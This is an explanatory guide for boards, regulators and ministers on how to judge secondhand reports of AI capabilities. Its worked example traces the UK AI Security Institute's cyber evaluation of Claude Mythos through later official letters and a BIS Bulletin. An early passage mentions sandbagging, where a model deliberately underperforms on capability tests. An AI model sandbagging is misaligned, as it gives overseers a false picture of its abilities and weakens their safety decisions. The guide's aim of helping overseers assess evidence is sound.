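# How nonexpert overseers should weigh secondhand reports of AI capabilities

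## Who tells boards, regulators and ministers what AI models can do

Company boards, regulators and government ministers make decisions about AI models without being able to test the models themselves. A board decides whether to approve a release, a regulator whether to open an inquiry, and a minister whether to ask parliament for new powers. Each decision depends partly on what they believe a model can do, such as find unknown flaws in banking software or coach a novice through laboratory work on a virus. That belief nearly always comes from somebody's account of a test.

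An *overseer* here is any person or body with authority over decisions about AI but without the expertise to run or check tests of AI models. A *capability claim* states that a particular model can do a particular thing under stated conditions. A *secondhand report* is an account of such a claim by someone who did not run the test. An *intermediary* is anyone or anything that passes the claim along, such as the tester's manager, a civil servant, a journalist or an AI system that summarises documents. The *reporting chain* is the sequence of intermediaries between the test and the overseer.

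Methods for testing AI models are still new. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that Governor Gavin Newsom requested, pointed to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". So an overseer has reason to doubt whether the test measured what matters, as well as whether the finding changed before it reached them.

### What a capability test measures

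The cheapest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. WMDP tests knowledge that could interest someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack, while SWE-bench uses real software repairs as tasks. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies use benchmark scores to compare models. A company may stop testing a new model if it scores consistently below an older one that the company already judged safe. Benchmarks give much weaker evidence about whether a person could do harm with a model's answers than about how models compare.

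Simulated tasks come closer to answering that question. The model works through a long stretch of a real activity in an artificial setting, such as breaking into a mock company network. A trial with human users, which testers call an uplift study, comes closer still. Researchers give one group of novices access to the model and another group none, set both the same sequence of steps, and compare success rates. If 30% of the assisted group and 20% of the unassisted group finish, the measured uplift is ten percentage points, though with 50 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce that gap. Uplift studies take longer and need experts on hand, so most of the numbers that reach an overseer come from benchmarks and simulations.

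A model's capability also differs from its tendency to use it, and both differ from the risk that follows. The European Union's code for developers of the most advanced models, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), lists capabilities, "propensities" and "affordances" as separate sources of risk. If testers find that a model can write a working attack on a common email server, they have found a capability. Whether the model does so when a user asks, or unprompted in the middle of some other job, is a propensity. Affordances are features of the model's set-up and surroundings, such as the tools it can reach and how closely people supervise it. The risk depends on all three, and on how many people want to attack such servers and how many servers still have the flaw. A report that says only that a model is "dangerous" or "safe" leaves out most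 of this information.

Low scores need as much care to interpret as high ones. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse the question, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. The Frontier Model Forum lists checking for refusals and sandbagging among good practices, since a low score alone doesn't show which of these caused it.

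Even a sound result holds only for the set-up that produced it. "The model" in a headline may be any of several versions, with or without safeguards, and with or without the ability to run code or search the web. The amount of computing also matters, because a model can often do better by reasoning for longer or trying again. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers report such choices, and records that Anthropic gave some weapons-related results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts at a task will succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67), so a report could accurately give either figure for the same model and task.

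Test results also depend on *capability elicitation*, the effort testers make to get a model to show its full ability. They may rewrite the instructions, train the model further on similar tasks, or build software around it that helps it plan and use tools. When a model fails, the result shows only that this team, with this much effort, did not get it to succeed. The EU Code requires developers to at least match the elicitation a plausible misuser could manage, and treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. It also requires them to revisit their conclusions when further training, new tools or more computing materially change what a model can do. A capability claim without a model version and date may therefore already be outdated.

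### Three reporting chains

No rule sets a single route for test results to reach an overseer. The table shows three typical routes. Law or the EU Code prescribes some of the documents, and the rest follow ordinary office practice, which varies.

| Link | Company board | Regulator | Minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Logs, transcripts and scores | Logs, transcripts and scores, which usually stay with the developer | Logs, transcripts and scores at a government institute |
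| First write-up | Internal evaluation report | Report or summary that the developer files | Technical report for officials and the developer |
| Judgement of what it means | Risk officer's assessment against the company's thresholds | Technical staff's review note | Policy officials' assessment, with security agencies' comments |
| Condensed version | Board paper of a few pages | Briefing for the agency's head | Written briefing of a page or two |
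| Meeting | Risk committee, then full board | Decision meeting | Oral briefing, often a short one |

The EU Code recommends how developers that have signed it should assign some of these roles. A board committee oversees the risks, a senior executive who must not also run research or product development monitors them, and an internal audit function gives the board a further view. Directors of a company that follows this pattern get at least one account from someone whose job is not to ship the model. At a company that only buys AI, such as a hospital group or a bank, information reaches the board through a longer chain, over which the board has less control. The chain starts with whatever the developer chose to publish, which then passes through a vendor or consultant and the company's own technology staff before anyone drafts a board paper.

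How directly regulators learn what a model can do varies a good deal by jurisdiction. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can read a developer's detailed report and ask for more raw samples. In New York, the information passes through more stages. Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, a large developer assesses the catastrophic risk from its own internal use of a model and sends a summary to an office in the Department of Financial Services. From 2028 that office will report yearly to the governor and legislative leaders. Its report must give incident information in anonymised and aggregated form, and may add anything else the office considers relevant to model safety. A capability finding that reaches the governor will have gone through an assessment, a summary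 and an annual report, and someone will have decided what to leave out at each stage.

In Britain, reports of what AI models can do can start inside government, where the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), AISI's findings inform policy decisions and daily work with AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Ministers typically get these findings from officials, who must fit them onto a page or two beside a recommendation. A minister may already have read a newspaper's version and heard a chief executive's. The next section traces one example, AISI's evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos model, back to the original test.

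### The formal channels in late 2026

The oldest formal document is the system card, which some companies call a model card. Developers publish it with a new model to describe the model's tests and safeguards. The practice began voluntarily, and American state law now builds on it.

California came first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information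 satisfies the duty. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

That section requires nothing specific about uncertainty. A developer need not give a margin of error, a confidence level or a list of what its tests could not detect. It may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. Hiding a serious weakness in a test in its report might break that rule, but the rule exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, provided it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can without compromising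 what they protect. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) wrote in its analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a reasonable case that lawmakers should begin by requiring disclosure, because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. A reporting format written for the benchmarks of 2025 would have become outdated. But without a fixed format, two system cards can both comply while differing on nearly everything an overseer would need to compare them.

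The transparency section of New York's RAISE Act, section 1421, is much like California's law in that it sets no standard format for reports and no duty to state uncertainty. It repeats California's list of contents almost word for word, although the legislature's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". The Department of Financial Services could add both requirements under its broad power to make rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives an effective date of January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer owes a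 report under it.

Illinois has enacted a similar law. It is unclear how long the state channels will last. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models. A later section covers the federal government's existing reviews of models, which are private.

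The EU Code goes much further into the evidence. It is voluntary, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as one way for developers to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, with enforcement scheduled to start a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

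A signatory must normally give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the major risks and explains how the testers ran and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how its scores compare with people's. It also contains at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office sees some material that the company did not pick.

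In the Model Report, the developer must explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems. It must also set out the conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold, and describe its safety margin, the allowance it makes for error when it decides that a risk is acceptable. That margin has to account for weak elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. But Samwald and colleagues do not require numbers. A developer may express its estimate of a risk as a single word such as "moderate", and error bars on test scores appear only among examples of good method. The public gets only a summary with high-level descriptions, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A director or national minister who reads the published version therefore sees less than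 the AI Office, which holds the Model Report itself.

AISI's publications differ in that they report on tests that government itself led. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of these tests. The factsheet promises readers "a clear, authoritative picture" of what the systems can and cannot do, but sets no rule for how AISI should express its doubts.

### Calibration, and two ways to be wrong

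None of these channels requires anyone to attach a numerical probability to a capability claim, but some advisers do. An overseer can eventually check those advisers' *calibration*, which is how closely their stated probabilities match outcomes. Suppose an adviser has given a 70% probability to each of 20 claims, such as "this model can complete the intrusion exercise without human help". If the adviser is well calibrated, about 14 of the claims will prove true, though the count could easily fall anywhere from 12 to 16 through chance. An overseer who took the 70% at face value had too much confidence in the claims if only 8 prove true, and too little if 19 do.

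Whether it is worse to trust a report too much or too little depends on whether the report is alarming or reassuring. A regulator who trusts an alarming report too much may hold back a useful model or write rules against a threat that does not exist, while one who trusts a reassuring report too much leaves banks and hospitals exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench policies that do not work, and those who wait may leave society open to serious harm. Blanket scepticism does not resolve the dilemma, because a minister who discounts every briefing will sometimes see through hype but will also discount accurate warnings.

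## Tracing a capability claim back to the test

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and shared it with only about 40 companies. By mid-April, the model dominated discussion among finance ministers and central bankers at their spring meetings in Washington, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Most of the European regulators and executives there had not been able to test it. "If what they say is true then it is obviously serious," one bank executive said, adding that it was too early to know.

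A nonexpert overseer can at least find out what a claim about a model rests on by following citations from the document in hand back to whoever ran the test. From each document, the overseer should copy the exact claim, every number with its unit, and every condition, because a paraphrase would be one more retelling. A *condition* is a fact about the test that changes what its result means, such as the absence of defenders or a limit on computing. The overseer should then put the documents in date order and note what each author dropped, added or reworded.

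### What AISI tested

Many British accounts of Mythos trace back to one post, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) published on April 13. AISI ran two kinds of test. In the first, called capture-the-flag, the model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

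The second kind was a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must chain many steps together. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems.

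Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI wrote that, for these reasons, it could not say for sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

A different condition, a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on the ranges, held the scores down. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. AISI therefore worded its main conclusion carefully, saying that Mythos is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it a way in.

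### The claim in five documents

Two days after AISI's post, technology secretary Liz Kendall, whose department contains AISI, and security minister Dan Jarvis wrote to British business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), cited AISI's test as a reason to strengthen defences. On April 21 the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to the operators of essential services that it oversees. Its letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited both AISI and the ministers. In May AISI explained its estimate of the pace of progress in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In July four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), whose members are central banks, published *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a Bulletin on what the new models mean for finance.

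| Document | Exact claim | Numbers | Conditions stated | Dropped, added or reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, April 13 | Mythos "represents a step up over previous frontier models" | 73% on expert tasks; takeover in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 of 32 steps on average | Network access given; no active defenders or defensive tools; no penalty for alarms; 100 million tokens per range attempt | The source. Does not specify which checkpoint of Mythos AISI tested |
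| Kendall and Jarvis, April 15 | "substantially more capable at cyber offence"; capabilities "doubling every 4 months" | 4 months, against 8 previously | None | Dropped every score and condition; reworded "step up"; added the doubling claim |
| Black, April 21 | "incrementally more capable in terms of exploitation of vulnerabilities"; "a clear escalation" | None | None | Dropped every score and condition; credited AISI with "incrementally"; added "clear escalation" |
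| AI Security Institute, May | Length of cyber tasks "had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024" | 4.7 months; 4.1 to 5.0 when single models are left out; newer Mythos 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 on the two ranges | Narrow tasks; 80% reliability; 2.5 million tokens per task; undefended ranges | Supplied the unit and conditions of the doubling claim; added a newer checkpoint |
| Aldasoro and colleagues, July | Models can "autonomously carry out sophisticated multi-step, multi-vulnerability cyber attacks" | 68.6% on expert tasks; takeover in "some attempts"; $5,000–$10,000 per attack | Planted flaws in the narrow tasks; token budgets, in the notes to a graph | Dropped the missing defenders and the 3 in 10; turned a token limit into consumption; added costs |

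Anyone tracing a claim should also check whether a document changed after publication. The update log on the government's page for the ministers' letter lists one later change, on April 22. It only added guidance to the cover page, so the wording in the table is what business leaders first received.

### "Substantially" and "incrementally"

In letters written within a week of each other, the ministers and the regulator described the same evaluation, one using the word "incrementally" and the other "substantially". Neither word is in AISI's post, which opens by reporting "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the multi-step simulations. "Incrementally" might well come from the first result and "substantially" from the second. Both the ministers and the regulator left out that there were two kinds of test with different results.

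Kendall and Jarvis may also have known more than AISI had published, because AISI is part of Kendall's department. Their wording could therefore be right even though it has no public source, but a company director who received the letter could not check it.

Black's letter attributes "incrementally" to AISI, so a telecoms executive would take it for the testers' own verdict. But Ofcom's staff probably drafted the sentence from the ministers' letter. Black wrote that the model was more capable "than any it has previously assessed", and the ministers had written "than any model we have previously assessed". AISI's post has no such phrase. When a document cites one source but shares wording like this with another, the shared wording is often the best evidence of its real source. Ofcom's letter does link directly to AISI's post, so a reader could recover all the missing conditions in a minute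 or two.

How much the missing conditions mattered depends on the reader. The ministers asked companies of every size to install updates, use strong passwords, keep backups and get certified under a basic government security scheme. AISI had found that Mythos could attack weakly defended networks, and recommended much the same basics. The network of a small manufacturer with no security staff is fairly similar to AISI's undefended range, so mentioning the lack of defenders would hardly have changed what the company ought to do. The board of a large bank with a team watching its network day and night would need to know that the test had no such team, because AISI had expressly left open what would happen against one.

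A claim does not always lose more detail when it goes through more retellings. Two trade publications were further from the test than the ministers were, but kept conditions that the ministers left out. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported the 3 successes in 10 attempts and quoted AISI on the lack of defenders in the test. CyberScoop also mentioned that the test had no defenders, and it kept the words "at least capable".

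### What was doubling every four months

The four-month doubling time in the ministers' letter does not come from the Mythos test. The April 13 post from the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives no doubling time. The day after the letter came out, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), an article by the technology trade association techUK, credited the figure to "AISI's latest report". Computer Weekly also reported it as AISI's finding, and neither article said what was doubling. The previous December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the doubling time at eight months for "some areas".

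AISI explains in its May post how it produced the newer estimate. It has a suite of narrow cyber tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. Its staff timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. They then ran each model on the tasks and used its success rates to estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. AISI calls this length the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 16 minutes. Finally, they fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best model available at each date and calculated the curve's doubling time.

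In February 2026 that calculation gave a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It measured the length of certain cyber tasks that models could do at a fixed reliability, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The ministers' phrase, "frontier model capabilities", covers far more. AISI's estimate does not show that AI was becoming twice as good at everything, or that the number of attacks would double by August, though a business leader could reasonably have understood the phrase either way.

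The UK government had described the same measure more precisely four months earlier. Its December press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that the duration of some cyber tasks that AI could complete without human direction was roughly doubling every eight months. That sentence includes both the unit and the domain, and it is no harder to read than the one in the letter.

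The number changed too. Kendall and Jarvis wrote 4 months, although 4.7 rounds to 5. They credited the figure to AISI but cited no published document, so it could be a truncated 4.7 or a newer estimate that AISI had not published. The difference is larger than it looks because growth compounds. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, which is about 5.9 for 4.7 months, 8 for 4 months, and 2.8 for the older rate of 8 months. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 94 minutes at the February rate and 128 minutes at the ministers' rate. AISI cautions that its curve is not a prediction, so these figures only show the effect of the rounding.

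Kendall and Jarvis also compare the four months with "every 8 months previously", as though one rate had followed the other. Eight months was AISI's estimate in November 2025. The 4.7-month estimate covers the time since late 2024, and most of that time had already passed by November. AISI does say that the doubling rate has accelerated. But the two estimates cover overlapping periods, and part of the difference may come from which models and months each calculation included.

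AISI got its range of 4.1 to 5.0 months for the doubling time by leaving out one model at a time and recalculating. The narrow range shows that the trend does not depend on any single model, but it is not a margin of error. The full uncertainty is wider because AISI lists other sources of doubt, such as human times that may be too long or too short, and the fact that only six tasks last eight hours or more. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, give some reassurance. AISI used METR's time horizons on software engineering to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024.

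The estimate dates from February, before the Mythos results, but readers of the letter would naturally connect the two because the sentence on doubling directly follows one about AISI's evaluation of Mythos. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both came out well above the 4.7-month trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even under the token limit, so the suite could no longer measure the full extent of its abilities. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The ministers' sentence was too broad about what was doubling, and it may also have understated how fast the newest models were improving at the tasks AISI measured.

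### The central bankers' version

Aldasoro and colleagues don't mention that AISI's networks were undefended. They describe the ranges as long multi-step attack simulations and report that Mythos and GPT-5.5 achieved a full takeover "in some attempts". Central banks and financial supervisors read BIS Bulletins, and this detail would have been more useful to them than to any other audience in this chain, because the institutions they oversee tend to have security teams and monitoring.

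The Bulletin puts Mythos's pass rate on expert-level tasks at 68.6% and cites AISI's April 13 post, where the figure is 73%. The source line under the Bulletin's graph names a different AISI document, the April 30 evaluation of GPT-5.5, so the economists probably took their number from there but cited the earlier post. The Bulletin doesn't explain why AISI's figure for Mythos changed. AISI might have rerun the tasks or changed the set.

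The gap of four or five points between the two Mythos scores would usually be too small to worry about, but here it determines which model ranks higher. The Bulletin reports that GPT-5.5 "performed even better" than Mythos, with 71.4%, which is above Mythos's score of 68.6% but below its score of 73%. The comparison with 68.6% is fairer because both figures come from the same graph in the April 30 results. Still, a supervisor who had read AISI's first post and then the Bulletin would have good reason to treat the two models as roughly level on these tasks.

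The Bulletin's cost estimate has a bigger problem. Aldasoro and colleagues write that a full attack chain "consumes approximately 100 million tokens", and from this they calculate a price of $5,000 to $10,000 per attack with Mythos. They cite no source for the 100 million in that passage, but it matches the token budget AISI allowed for each attempt, which the Bulletin gives in the notes to its graph. That budget is an upper limit, so a successful attempt may use far fewer tokens, while a failed one may use them all. If every attempt did use the full budget and 3 in 10 succeeded, an attacker would pay for about 3.3 attempts per success, or roughly $17,000 to $33,000.

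The economists add that cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek could bring the cost down to $50 or $100. That estimate is only a price for tokens, and the Bulletin shows only Mythos and GPT-5.5 completing the simulated attack. A board that copied "$50 per attack" into its risk register would record a figure that nobody in this chain had tested.

The wording also became stronger between the test and the account by Aldasoro and colleagues. They say the turning point comes when a model can "reliably link steps" in an attack, and that Mythos was the first to reach it. Mythos succeeded in three of ten takeover attempts, which is striking, but few people would call it reliable.

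### Which description held up

By the time the Bulletin appeared, better evidence was available, and most of it supported the stronger descriptions. In May, AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos (a later saved version of the same model). The newer checkpoint took over "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", which the earlier one had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be partly due to chance, as a later section explains, but the success on "Cooling Tower" also suggests improvement.

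In June, the research group Epoch AI published a review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes an early checkpoint from a much stronger "April" version that Anthropic's partners received on April 7. The review identifies the model that completed "Cooling Tower" as the April version. So the evaluation that Kendall and Jarvis cited on April 15 seems to have measured a weaker model than the one the partners already had. None of the April documents included this information, and anyone who had known it would have raised their estimate of Mythos.

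Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, so even the low end is clearly ahead. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The index is not fully independent of AISI because it includes AISI's capture-the-flag and range results, and Epoch AI names the ranges among the tests that contributed most to the jump.

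Epoch AI thought the size of the advance in finding flaws was unclear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and with that much spending, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, had already used several AI scanners on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw and gave four false alarms.

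This evidence fits the word "substantially" better than "incrementally", at least for exploit development. Black's letter applied "incrementally" specifically to the "exploitation of vulnerabilities", the area where Epoch AI found the clearest jump. The letter's next sentence, which used the phrase "clear escalation", was more accurate. "Incrementally" might still prove fair for the discovery of flaws.

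The ministers dropped every condition, yet later tests supported the adverb they chose. It helps to record dropped conditions separately from exaggeration. An account exaggerates when it leads readers to a higher estimate than the evidence supports, but a dropped condition can push the estimate either way. A reader who never learns that the range had no defenders will probably overestimate Mythos's chances against a bank. Leaving out the token limit or the words "at least" has the opposite effect, because both were signs that the model could do more than it had shown. Next to each dropped condition in the table, a tracer can write "up" or "down" to show how learning of it would change the reader's estimate. If every entry is "down", the account has probably exaggerated. The table for the ministers' letter would have both "up" and "down" entries.

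Later tests supported the claim, but that doesn't make up for the letter's inadequate sourcing. On April 15, a reader of the letter couldn't tell whether "substantially" was well-founded or careless, and that would have been just as true if the later tests had contradicted it.

The later evidence on Mythos didn't answer the question AISI had left open about well-defended systems either. AISI came closer to answering it on December 1, with other models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion.

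The five hours in that headline is the time for the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168, still far below the Bulletin's price for an attack with Mythos on an easier network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching or responding, and that a set-up error gave the models a foothold inside the network that AISI had not intended. A bank's board should conclude that the best models can now get through good automated defences when nobody is watching. Whether they could do it with a security team responding is still untested, and AISI has not yet run Mythos on this range.

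## What is lost and added when findings are summarised and retold

The ministers, regulators and economists who retold AISI's findings on Mythos all changed them, and nothing suggests that any meant to mislead. An honest writer who is short of space can distort a finding by leaving out a condition, rounding a number, widening its scope, stating a possibility as a fact, or describing success in a test as a real-world ability.

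A summary that leaves out a test's conditions can make a model look worse than it is. On one public leaderboard, a general-purpose AI agent trailed a system built for airline customer service by 13 points on tasks that used the airline's database. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grading software, which had scored only about half of the general agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. The gap closed once Liu graded the other half. Anyone who repeated the 13-point gap without saying how many conversations had been graded would have understated the agent's ability.

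Rounding does the most harm near 0% and 100%. If a writer turns "99% of errors caught" into "all errors caught", readers will think no errors are missed, when in fact ten in every thousand are.

A finding's scope usually widens when people retell a result on a few tasks as a statement about a whole field. For example, the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how many evaluations found that AI agents make progress on research tasks where success is easy to check, which prompted speculation that AI was about to automate AI research in general.

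*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a possibility being restated as fact. A radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind a patient's breastbone. When a small language model paraphrased the report, it attributed the space to the disease without qualification.

The step from test result to real-world ability is the easiest to miss, because the result itself may be sound. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch AI's index of capability benchmarks. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave them and four other models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. A minister who is correctly told that these two models lead the index could still conclude, wrongly, that they can replace an analyst.

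### Passing a warning along a chain of ten people

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) recorded how a message about risk changed as it passed along 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain read six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, on a computer for 18 minutes. The researchers then shut down the computer, and the first person told a second about triclosan in an open conversation. The second told a third, and so on.

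The researchers tracked 61 pieces of information through the conversations. In a chain that they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces. Thirteen of them reached the next conversation, and three reached the end, all three distorted. People along the way added seven pieces, two of which lasted to the end. Losses were heaviest at the start of the chains. After that, each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step, so only about half would survive three more retellings (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). No kind of information lasted significantly better than the others.

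The chains also diverged. On average, 53% of the information in one chain's message was absent from another's at the first position, and 87% was absent by the tenth. Two ministers who hear about the same test through separate chains may therefore learn almost entirely different details.

The message kept its slant better than its content. Moussaïd and colleagues labelled each sentence as negative, positive or neutral about triclosan, and found that negative statements survived longer. In their fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements and 11% of the positive ones remained at the tenth position. At those rates, a balanced message would end up about two-thirds negative.

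Retelling doesn't always favour alarm, however. Speakers tended to bend the message towards their own view, though the correlation was a modest 0.25, and that slant shifted how listeners judged the risk. When the researchers simulated both effects on a computer, a neutral message passed among like-minded people drifted towards their initial beliefs. In a department where most people think AI is overhyped, the same process could weaken a well-founded warning.

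Trained officials should lose fewer details than these volunteers did. The volunteers were unfamiliar with triclosan, earned a flat 15 euros, and could not look anything up. An official usually has the document at hand, knows something about the subject and may have to answer for a mistake. The fall from 30 details to three is therefore a poor guide to written briefings, though it may reflect what happens when a minister repeats an adviser's informal spoken remarks to colleagues. The finding about slant probably applies better to officials, because a writer who has the document can still pick the points that fit their own view.

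### Exaggeration in the first condensed version

Better evidence on written accounts comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the article in one of three ways.

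| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated when the release did | News stories that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice than the article gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim of cause and effect from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about people from studies of animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% |

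Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press releases. The study doesn't prove that the releases caused it, because a press officer and a journalist might each exaggerate the same exciting finding independently. But the differences are large, and journalists whose source was accurate seldom exaggerated. A researcher's approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since scientists approve university press releases, as Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) point out in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*.

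Exaggeration did not bring the universities significantly more coverage, and the 2014 study found no sign that caveats reduced coverage. Of the releases with a caveat about a causal claim, 69% led to at least one news story, compared with 51% of those without, though caveats were so rare that the difference could be chance. It may also be possible to reduce exaggeration. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that press releases overstated causes less often after the research on exaggeration.

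The closest equivalent of a press release in AI is the first condensed version of a test, such as an executive summary or a developer's announcement. An overseer with time for only one comparison should probably check that document against the full evaluation. Applying results from mice to people also resembles applying results from a simulated network to a real bank, and news stories shared this exaggeration with the releases more consistently than any other. The rates of 33% to 40% don't apply directly to government, since civil servants have less need than press officers to attract attention, but civil servants face other pressures, which the next section covers.

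### AI summarisers as a link in the chain

An official may use an AI model to condense a 200-page report, which adds an intermediary to the reporting chain. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that dropped the limits on who or what a finding covered, changed a result from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

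In one source, researchers found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

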